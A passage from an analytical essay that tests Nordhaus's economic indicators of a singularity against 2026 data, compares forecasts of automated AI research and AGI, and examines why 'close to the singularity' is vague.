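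The two dates are straight-line extrapolations. Nordhaus calls this method primitive, and it leaves out the acceleration he was testing for, so the wait is a century only if the trends continue unchanged. He also did not know why capital's share was rising. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors.

The last test in the table responds to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics missed a productivity explosion in Silicon Valley. For example, a phone now includes a torch, a map and a weather forecast, but the statistics count these free services as worth nothing. Nordhaus replied in the 2015 paper that consumers' purchases of information technology were only about 2.5% of GDP. He calculated that even if the statistics understated productivity growth in these products by 10% a year, they would understate overall growth by just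 0.025 points.

That is an arithmetic slip, since 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points. An error of that size would matter, because US labour productivity growth fell by 0.7 points, from 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 to 1.6% since, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute in Washington. The test in the revision avoids this calculation. If the computers that businesses buy were much better than the statistics record, those businesses would appear to produce more and more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no general sign of this.

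### Hanson's criticism

In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson concluded that the model itself had failed, because four of the six changes it predicts went in the opposite direction in the data. The best estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are also below 1, while the model needs a value above 1. He noted that other economic models of a singularity are possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

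This weakens the conclusion that no singularity is near. The failed tests are good evidence that the US economy was not on the path Nordhaus simulated, but much weaker evidence about an acceleration that starts in some other way, such as AI speeding up its own development. Participants in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, similarly objected that Nordhaus applied a model with strong assumptions to a small amount of fairly recent data.

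The elasticity is a particularly uncertain guide to the future. Albrecht confirms in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below 1, but these estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them. In Nordhaus's example, cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while removing the last pilot makes it infinite. Data on the first change are little help in predicting the second, so the elasticity could rise sharply once AI can do whole jobs.

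### The same tests in 2026

US productivity growth has improved since Nordhaus wrote. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official figures showing that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter. Quarterly figures are erratic, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1%. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, but that is only about the normal rate before 2007. Growth also slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

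Economists disagree about how much of the improvement comes from AI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, saw a productivity revival and called it "a wake-up call". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the pattern across industries looks more like firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running — But It’s Losing Some Steam* notes that more of the growth in 2025 came from extra labour and capital and less from efficiency. Whatever the cause, growth is far below 20%, with business output up 2.3% over the year to the third quarter.

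Wages still fail the test. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the same year, about half as fast as productivity.

Capital's share has kept rising. Workers received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, leaving 47% for capital. At the rates Nordhaus measured, 0.42 points a year for these businesses and 0.47 for the whole economy, capital's share would reach 80% between about 2097 and 2105. He projected around 2100, so the share is still roughly in line with his projection and shows no sign of accelerating.

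The evidence on information capital is more favourable to a singularity than it was in 2015. The Stanford lab reports that software and research continue to grow as a share of business assets. The share of information-processing equipment, which was falling in Nordhaus's data, has recovered to its level in the early 2000s.

Prices of this equipment have recently risen, while Nordhaus's theory predicts that they should fall. The largest AI companies committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, finds that demand from AI has pushed up prices, including those of memory chips. This may not count against a singularity, because a rush to build AI could easily cause shortages, which Nordhaus's model leaves out.

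Three of the tests have no reliable update. The Stanford lab left out the elasticity and the productivity that official statistics miss because nobody regularly estimates them. It left out the ratio of capital to output because economists disagree about which way it should move. The ratio might fall if machines became so productive that output grew faster than the stock of machines. Nordhaus expected it to rise, partly because he counted a better computer as more capital.

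The lab added other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. As of 1 July 2026, it rated two as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two rated strong are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab compares recent data with what it would expect if each trend had gone flat in 2010, so a series can get the top rating without accelerating if it keeps rising as it did before.

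### Spending on AI and work done by AI

Companies' spending on AI also affects output. In a November 2026 discussion, the economist Jason Furman put the AI boom's contribution to US growth at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points (IBTimes UK, *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*). Building data centres adds to output, and so do rising share prices, because shareholders feel richer and spend more.

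Building data centres adds much less to output than it costs because, on Furman's estimate, about 75% of the investment is spent on imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so a chip from Taiwan adds nothing to the American figure. Earlier estimates differed enormously over how to treat imports, with economists attributing 92%, 39% or none of US growth in 2025 to AI investment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). The research firm Capital Economics puts the contribution at 0.3 percentage points of growth, as CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports.

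None of these estimates measures what AI does, since building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP that year even if it is never used.

### How much warning the economy would give

Nordhaus hoped that his tests would provide "early warning signs" (2021 article, opening pages reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus*, 2024). In his simulation they would, because capital's share rises for decades before growth passes 20%. A faster process would give less warning, and one that began inside a few laboratories might give almost none.

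One reason is that the AI industry is still small. In the same discussion with Furman, the economist Jared Bernstein put its revenue at just under $300 billion a year. That is about 1% of the $31 trillion US economy. Even if all of this revenue counted as American output, doubling it in a year would add only about one percentage point to growth, which normal year-to-year variation could hide. A model that a laboratory uses only for its own research brings in no revenue.

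Statistics also lag behind events. In the earlier example with r = 2, AI software becomes a thousand times as efficient in 20 months, during which the government would publish about six quarterly growth figures. The Stanford lab averages its data over a year, so its average would include data from before the explosion for the first 12 of those months.

Businesses then need time to make use of better AI. They have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, which at first costs money without producing more to sell. Liberty Street Economics describes how this can make measured productivity lag behind the technology.

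Because of these delays, an ordinary economy is only weak evidence against a nearby singularity, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within two years. Suppose also that the economy has a 90% chance of looking ordinary today if the explosion is coming in that time, and a 98% chance if it isn't. Seeing an ordinary economy should then lower the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 19%, while seeing a clearly abnormal one should raise it to 56%.

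Interest rates might give earlier warning than the other indicators, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. The Stanford lab rated real interest rates as neutral in its June 2026 edition and as mild evidence in July. But rates also rise for ordinary reasons, such as heavy government borrowing, and they would give no warning of an explosion that investors did not expect.

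If US growth reached 10% a year while capital's share of income rose by several points annually, it would be strong evidence that machines were already replacing labour across the economy. A recovery from the pandemic or a boom in construction could not plausibly explain this combination. These figures would not establish that AI was designing its own successors, since growth in Nordhaus's simulation passes 20% without any machine doing so.

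## What do forecasters expect, and of which event?

In late 2026 one prominent researcher warned of a possible AI takeover within a year, while a panel of experts gave 2050 as its median date for AI that outperforms professionals. Much of that gap is because the forecasts are about different events. Some of it is real disagreement, since two forecasters writing in the same spring gave probabilities of 30% and 60% for nearly the same event by the same date.

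*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people might mean by AI "timelines": an AI with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death. A forecaster could expect the abilities in 2028 and a visible takeover in 2040, or never, without contradiction.

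### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, uses these milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) automates coding completely and has research judgement comparable to that of the best human AI researcher.
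- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do any job that people do on a computer.

The SAR is the closest of these to full RSI, because a laboratory with one could continue its research without people. In *2027*, The Random Archivist describes the group's forecasts of 10 November.

In May, Jack Clark forecast when an AI would train a more powerful successor with no human involved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he brought his date forward in October. However, he was then writing about when full recursive self-improvement would "become possible", which could happen before any company tries it.

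Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback and a member of OpenAI's board, gave several warnings in November. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes one about the next six months, and *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) quotes one about the next three years.

The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The table also includes Scott Alexander's forecast, from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and the median on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The Metaculus figure comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog (2026).

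| Who | Event | Date or probability | When they said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | A disaster that kills very many people, or the overthrow of the government | "Reasonable chance" within six months | November 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, all six researchers | SAR, if nobody deliberately slows AI much | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
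| AI Futures Project, one extrapolation | SAR, if the recent pace continues | 65% by the end of 2027; median July 2027 | November 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Jack Clark | Full RSI becomes possible | More likely in 2027 than he had thought; previously favoured 2028 | October 2026 |
| Jack Clark | AI trains a better successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027; 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 |
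| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | Still its target in November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | AGI | Median February 2033 | September 2026 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs | 25% by 2027; 50% by 2034; 75% by 2045 | June 2026 |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens by 2100 | Median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
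| Experts | The same | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |

The medians of 2047 and 2050 assume that the milestone arrives this century, which can make it seem more likely by those dates than experts think it is. For example, an expert who sees an 80% chance that it arrives this century, and whose median is 2050 if it does, sees only a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050.

Christiano gave no number, and a "reasonable chance" might be 5% or 40%. Someone could see an alarming 10% risk of disaster within six months and still think decades of ordinary progress are the most likely course. Mother Jones notes that even most people who fear such disasters think they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

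Accounts of the companies' forecasts can also differ on which event is predicted. *Monday AI Radar 23* describes Anthropic as on track to fully automate AI research as soon as early 2027. According to The Random Archivist, Anthropic called it plausible that AI could by then "fully automate or dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Dramatic acceleration is a much lower bar than full automation, because a company could reach it with all its researchers still at work.

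A forecast for one event tells us little about another. In October, for example, Clark wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" and also forecast full RSI for the following year. In his usage, the singularity can begin before AI is able to design its successors.

### How much depends on the definition

A 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one version of the question, they asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In another, they asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes.

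An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain this, because respondents to both versions were told to predict what machines would be capable of and ignore whether anyone would use them. A random selection of researchers answered each version, so the two groups probably had similar beliefs about AI.

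The most likely explanation is that the wording changed what people pictured. "Every task" may bring to mind short, separate jobs that AI already does fairly well, while "every occupation" suggests a surgeon's or teacher's whole working day. Neither median reflects a settled belief. The survey can still pick up changes over time, since both medians were earlier than in the 2022 edition, which gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

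The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) makes it possible to compare forecasts across several definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who discussed the questions in teams over four months. Hadshar sets out the results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| Milestone | What would count | Superforecasters | AI experts |
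|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answers questions in many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and learns the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play | Median 2060 | Median 2046 |
| AGI, by one person's verdict | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050; 75% by 2100 | 46% by 2050; 87% by 2100 |
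| AGI, by its effect on work | Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or causes an equally profound transformation | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI | World output in some year is more than 15% above its previous record | 3.8% by 2070 | 15% by 2070 |

The definitions test for different things. An AI could pass all four tests for advanced AI and still be unable to hold down a job. The definition based on Bostrom's verdict doesn't specify what would convince him. Official statistics could settle the question about growth, but AI might replace human researchers years before world output rose by 15%.

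If the superforecasters' probability for Bostrom's verdict rose steadily between 2050 and 2100, it would be about 42% in 2070. For the same year, they gave 13% for AI that replaces human labour and 3.8% for rapid growth, so their answer varied up to elevenfold with the choice of event. The choice of group mattered less in this tournament. AI experts' answers differed from the superforecasters' by a factor of 1.5 for labour and about 4 for growth.

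These comparisons are rough. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, and only nine answered the one about advanced AI. The last two rows come from a survey after the tournament, when forecasters no longer had prizes to win or teams to consult. Some of the AI experts also contradicted themselves. Their median probability for 15% growth was 15% by 2070 but only 5% by 2100, although the later deadline allows 30 more years. The median could be lower for 2100 only if some experts gave that deadline a lower probability than 2070.

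On Metaculus, "AGI" refers to more than one event. On the day the tournament's forecasts closed, the site's median forecast was 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. The reader who reported February 2033 did not say which question that date was for.

### What forecasters disagree about

Different definitions do not explain the whole range of dates forecast in 2026. An SAR has to excel at only one kind of work, while the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires AI to beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a good reason to forecast a later date for the milestone, since it depends on the occupation AI takes longest to master. But it explains a twenty-year gap only if an AI that can do all AI research needs about another twenty years to master the other occupations.

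People who expect an intelligence explosion think it would need far less. Mowshowitz argues that a laboratory with an SAR would use it to build better AI and would soon have a TED-AI. In April 2025, the median forecasts of Eli Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, for a superhuman coder and for AI that beats top experts were only one year apart. On this view, the milestones arrive so close together that it hardly matters which one a forecaster picks. If no explosion follows, they could be decades apart. Forecasters therefore also disagree about the size of the gap.

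Forecasters also disagree about when AI will be able to do the research. In spring 2026, an AI forecaster raised his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from 15% to 30%, according to daily.dev's *Import AI 453*. A few weeks later, Clark gave a 60% chance to nearly the same event, an AI that trains its successor without people by the same date.

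Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 led to a similar disagreement. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out what the company meant precisely enough to test the prediction. It gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true but considers such an AI more likely than not within ten years, so the two sides differ mainly over the date.

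Much of the disagreement is about whether progress will speed up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expected something like AGI and an intelligence explosion within three to four years if the trends of spring 2026 continued, and within one to two if they accelerated. Alexander calls the effect of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, because nobody has seen what happens when a lab has far more AI talent than computing power.

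Alexander's forecasts also separate ability from use. His median is 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs, and he gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within the next ten years after that. Simply adding ten years to the median gives about 2044. Either date could answer the question of when AI will "take over office work".

As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. There were only nine experts, so one or two of them could have caused the increase, but the result doesn't support the idea that experts would agree if they talked for longer.

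### Dates that stayed and dates that moved

Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a window with four years left. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045 and expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. He expected AI to reach human level by 2029, 16 years before the singularity, and kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. He relies on long trends in computing, which a few surprising AI models barely affect.

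The *AI 2027* team bases its dates on recent measurements of AI and has moved them several times. When the scenario came out in April 2025, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its medians were later. Many readers took the title as the date the team expected. The most likely year can be well before the median. For example, if a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. According to MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, forecasts on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold had the same pattern at the time, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median of 2031.

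The team first moved its dates later. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts went from 2031 to 2033 by July 2025, after corrections to the team's model. In December a new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. News reports compared the new medians with the year in the title, which made the change look larger than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that his dates had been later than 2027 from the start and were now "a bit longer still", around 2030.

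By April 2026 the team had begun moving its dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for a TED-AI became about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo (2026) says the dates changed because new models and a revised METR test suggested that AI's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

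A rough calculation shows how much such changes affect the forecast date. Todd gives Opus 4.6 an 80% time horizon of about one hour. With 2,000 hours in a working year, reaching three years from there takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The date is therefore about two years earlier, and the faster doubling accounts for 19 of the 25 months. The team's model is more complicated because it also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, but it depends on the same uncertain doubling time.

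In August the group added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI helps their programmers. Its dates became only slightly earlier, the AI Futures Project reported. The large move in November came mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which showed more acceleration than was likely under the group's models. The group titled its update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to a list of AI Futures Project posts. The scenario's title had named the same year, which was by then weeks away.

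Even good forecasters will sometimes move their dates earlier and sometimes later, because new evidence can point either way. A group that always had to move its dates in the same direction would have a bias it could have corrected. But the size of these moves, which were based on a handful of new models and one company's data, suggests that the dates may move again.

Clark based his shift in October on narrower evidence, citing advances in mathematics that seemed creative and a test called TasteVal, which measures how well AI plans experiments and interprets the results. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), each of 20 models proposed experiments for eight research problems, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of 24 human experts with 2.3 times less computing power for experiments.

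On that measure, the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result doubled only every 14.6 months. The test also did not require the models to choose a research problem or train a new AI. It therefore supports Clark's view that AI is gaining an important research skill, but it is weak evidence that full RSI will be possible in 2027.

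### Who the forecasters are

Most people who spend their careers forecasting an intelligence explosion already thought one was likely. That does not make them wrong, and some have good records. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a later reader could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, a research institute. *AI 2027* has a mixed record. Its team judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. But a discussion on Second Thoughts notes that AI's contribution to research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while AI companies' revenue later overtook the prediction.

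These forecasters are also a small group who share their evidence. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano, and many of the forecasts that changed in November did so because of the same METR assessment. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently. Others read the assessment more cautiously. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) mentions sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

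Company staff see models and results that outsiders can't, but they have an interest in what people believe about their products. They can also influence the date, because a company that sets a target for an automated researcher will direct money and staff towards it. OpenAI's March 2028 target is therefore a statement of intent as well as a prediction.

Researchers qualified for the 2023 survey by publishing papers on AI, regardless of their skill at forecasting. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, though the site scores their accuracy. Some participants in the 2022 tournament thought Metaculus users tended to expect advances in AI too soon.

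Superforecasters have the best general record, but they earned it mainly on short-term political and economic questions. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or to events decades ahead. Their views on AI have also changed a lot. In the winter of 2022–23, they gave a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070. By 2026, their median date for AI that beats professionals at non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047. The second milestone is easier because it excludes physical work, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the tournament, they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but in 2026 their median was three years earlier than the experts'.

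## Why is "close to the singularity" so hard to pin down?

A forecast that computing will be "close to the singularity" by 2040 is harder to judge than one that names a single ability and a date. "Close" has no clear threshold, and people disagree about how to measure the distance. The forecast also makes sense only if there is a singularity to be close to.

### The paradox of the heap

Philosophers have studied words without sharp boundaries since antiquity, usually through the example of a heap of sand. A million grains, suitably arranged, make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But anyone who accepts that step and repeats it 999,999 times must conclude that a single grain is a heap. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) holds that any theory of vague language has to solve this paradox.

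The word "close" has the same problem. Suppose the singularity arrives on 1 January 2045. The day before is certainly close to it. If moving one day earlier never changes whether a date is close, then two days before is also close, and after about 365,000 such steps, 1 January 1045 is close too.

Words like "close" have borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word applies. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) uses baldness as an example. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly wasn't, but common usage doesn't fix the number of hairs at which baldness begins. More facts don't help, since someone who counted every hair on a borderline head still wouldn't know whether to call the person bald.

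The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. "Bank" is ambiguous because it can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. "Singularity" is also ambiguous because it can mean accelerating change, a prediction horizon or an intelligence explosion, and each of these meanings is vague. A forecaster who specifies which one they mean removes the ambiguity, but the term remains vague.

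### How to judge a borderline outcome

Suppose someone predicts that by 2040 machines will have sped up progress so much that people can't follow it. When 2040 comes, AI does nearly all the research at the leading laboratories, and progress is six times as fast as it would be without AI. Specialists can still follow their own fields, but only with AI's help and several months late. Whether the prediction has come true depends partly on what vagueness is, and philosophers have three main accounts of it.

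On the epistemic account, a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. *Vagueness*, a survey chapter for a Routledge companion to the philosophy of language, describes this as the idea that vagueness is mostly our ignorance of where words stop applying. On this view, there is one grain whose removal ends the heap, and perhaps progress becomes too fast to follow at a speed-up of exactly 6.3. The prediction is therefore true or false, and the forecaster can treat the position of the boundary like any other unknown.

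The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* has a curve for "tall" that could serve this purpose. The cut-off for men follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 185 cm has an 84% chance of being above the cut-off and a man of 175 cm a 16% chance. The usual objection to the epistemic account is that it's hard to see what could have set the line at 6.3 rather than 6.4, since nobody who uses the words ever chose a number.

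Supervaluationists hold that the line can acceptably be drawn in many places. A statement is true if it is true wherever the line is acceptably drawn, false if it is false on all of those lines, and otherwise neither. If some acceptable lines lie at a speed-up of 3 and others at 20, it is neither true nor false that a speed-up of 6 is enough. They answer the paradox by pointing out that on every acceptable line, some single grain makes the difference. So it is false that no grain ever does, even though nobody can say which grain it is. A weakness of this view is that the range of acceptable lines is itself vague, since it's unclear whether a line at 2.9 would be acceptable.

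Degree theorists say truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1, so the prediction might be 0.6 true. Each step in the argument about the heap is nearly true, but the small shortfalls add up over a million steps. Critics reply that choosing 0.6 over 0.61 is as arbitrary as drawing a sharp line.

For example, a forecaster might think there is a 40% chance that the event will clearly have happened by 2040, a 30% chance that it clearly won't have, and a 30% chance that the outcome will be borderline.

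| Account | A borderline outcome is | The forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp line nobody can know | True or false, but nobody can tell which | 55% chance of being true, if the line is equally likely to fall on either side |
| Truth on every acceptable line | Neither true nor false | 40% true, 30% false, 30% no verdict |
| Degrees of truth | Partly true | Average truth of 0.55, if borderline outcomes are half true on average |

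The 55% chance of being completely right is different from the expected partial credit of 0.55. The forecaster needs to know how the judge will treat borderline outcomes. If the judge cancels bets on them, the chance of winning a bet that stands is 40 in 70, or 57%. If borderline outcomes count as failures, the chance is 40%, and if they count as successes, it is 70%. That 30-point gap is the probability of a borderline outcome, so better wording narrows it by making such outcomes rarer.

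### Four measures of distance

All three accounts assume that people agree on the scale, such as the number of grains for a heap or height for "tall". But people who call the singularity close may be thinking of the time left, the abilities AI still lacks, the inputs it still needs, or how much AI already speeds up research.

Most listeners probably take "close" to mean that little time is left, but until the event happens, the time left can only be forecast. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a recent example of how wrong such forecasts can be. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, more than eight years away, according to a post by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.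 If 2035 was a median, the forecasters may have given earlier dates a fair chance, but anyone who asked them that week whether a proof was close would still have got the wrong answer.

AI can be tested today, but its missing capability is still hard to measure because nobody knows what score full RSI needs, or whether any score on current tests would be enough. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a record at the time, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. If full RSI needed a score of 200, the gap would be 26 points, or a little under two years at the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured.

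The distance also depends on the test. One possible goal is for AI to complete, with 80% success, a task that would take a person a working year. By Naam's comparison, forecasts based on benchmarks put the 80% time horizon at about nine hours, while real tasks at OpenAI put it at 16 minutes. The goal is about eight doublings away from nine hours and about thirteen from 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, reaching the goal would take about two and a half years from the first estimate and more than four from the second. Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR doesn't expect better tests to solve the problem soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

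Percentages are particularly misleading. In October 2026 the leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its own staff on a set of real work tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

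Inputs are easier to count. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added for AI each quarter has been doubling every nine months. At that pace, it would increase a hundredfold in about five years. A forecaster who believed that the singularity required only a hundred times the capacity could call it five years away. But a laboratory with every chip it needs might still lack one idea. Counting its inputs would suggest that it was close to the singularity, even though the idea could take a month or thirty years to find.

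The research speed-up has the advantage of measuring something that is already happening. It was probably about 1.7 at Anthropic in late 2026. But to use it to measure how far away the singularity is, we have to choose a speed-up that counts as arrival, and even a high speed-up may not lead to a runaway. In the earlier example, where AI can't speed up a tenth of the work, a laboratory working at nine times its old pace would be near its limit of ten times, but no closer to a runaway.

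### A curve that reaches infinity

The measures give completely different results on a hyperbolic curve such as x = C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T. In the table, x is the level of technology and C is 10.

| Years left before T | Level x | Growth rate at that moment | Time until x next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% a year | 50 years |
| 10 | 1 | 10% a year | 5 years |
| 1 | 10 | 100% a year | 6 months |
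| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000% a year | 18 days |

We can be close to the singular point in time, but never in level. Every level in the table is infinitely far below infinity, so 100 is no nearer to it than 0.1, and the same is true of the level the day before T. Ten years before T, the level is a tenth of what it will be one year before T, so someone who waits for impressive technology will tend to call the event distant until late.

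The growth rate is more informative because, if the curve is hyperbolic, it equals 1/(T − t). Growth of 10% a year then means the singularity is ten years away. The same growth rate on a different curve doesn't imply this. Savings that earn 10% interest also grow by 10% a year, but they grow exponentially and never become infinite.

Ordinary exponential growth has no T. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly points out that no date on an exponential curve is special, so someone plotting progress in 1800 would have seen the steep part just ahead, and so will someone a thousand years from now. Kelly also thinks that people living through a transition can't see it. He illustrates this with a joke about the origin of language, in which one caveman announces that they are all talking and another asks what he means by "talking".

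Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agrees that the singularity is not a discrete event and that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where density is finite but seeing further is difficult. He says that when the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand people cared. Years later, another three doublings, from 10 million to 80 million nodes, had a far greater effect on society.

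The reply refutes the claim that no point on the curve matters more than another. If certain levels of technology transform society, progress can approach them in both time and capability. But people must then decide how much transformation counts as the singularity, which brings back the problem of the heap.

### Close to something that may not exist

Being "close to the singularity" presupposes that there is an end point to reach, and the current rate of progress doesn't show whether there is one.

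In two hypothetical worlds, AI makes research 1.7 times as fast today. In both, AI then takes over all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The worlds differ only in r, the returns to research, which is 1.2 in one and 0.7 in the other. The figures below follow from the earlier model, with λ = 1.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
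| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.3 months | 8.1 months |
| Third doubling | 4.8 months | 10.9 months |
| Time to 32 times the efficiency | 2 years | 4.9 years |
| Time to 1,000 times | 3.1 years | 27 years |
| Formula reaches infinity | After 4.6 years | Never |

At the start, the first world is less than five years from a runaway, while the second will never have one. A year later, the timing of the second doubling differs between them by less than three months, which noisy measurements could easily hide. The published estimates of r are too uncertain to distinguish the two worlds in advance.

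A complete description of today's computers would not settle whether the singularity is close. The doomsday equation, for example, predicted a singularity in world population on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, the equation gave a population of over 2 trillion, but the actual population was a little over 8 billion and no singularity was coming.

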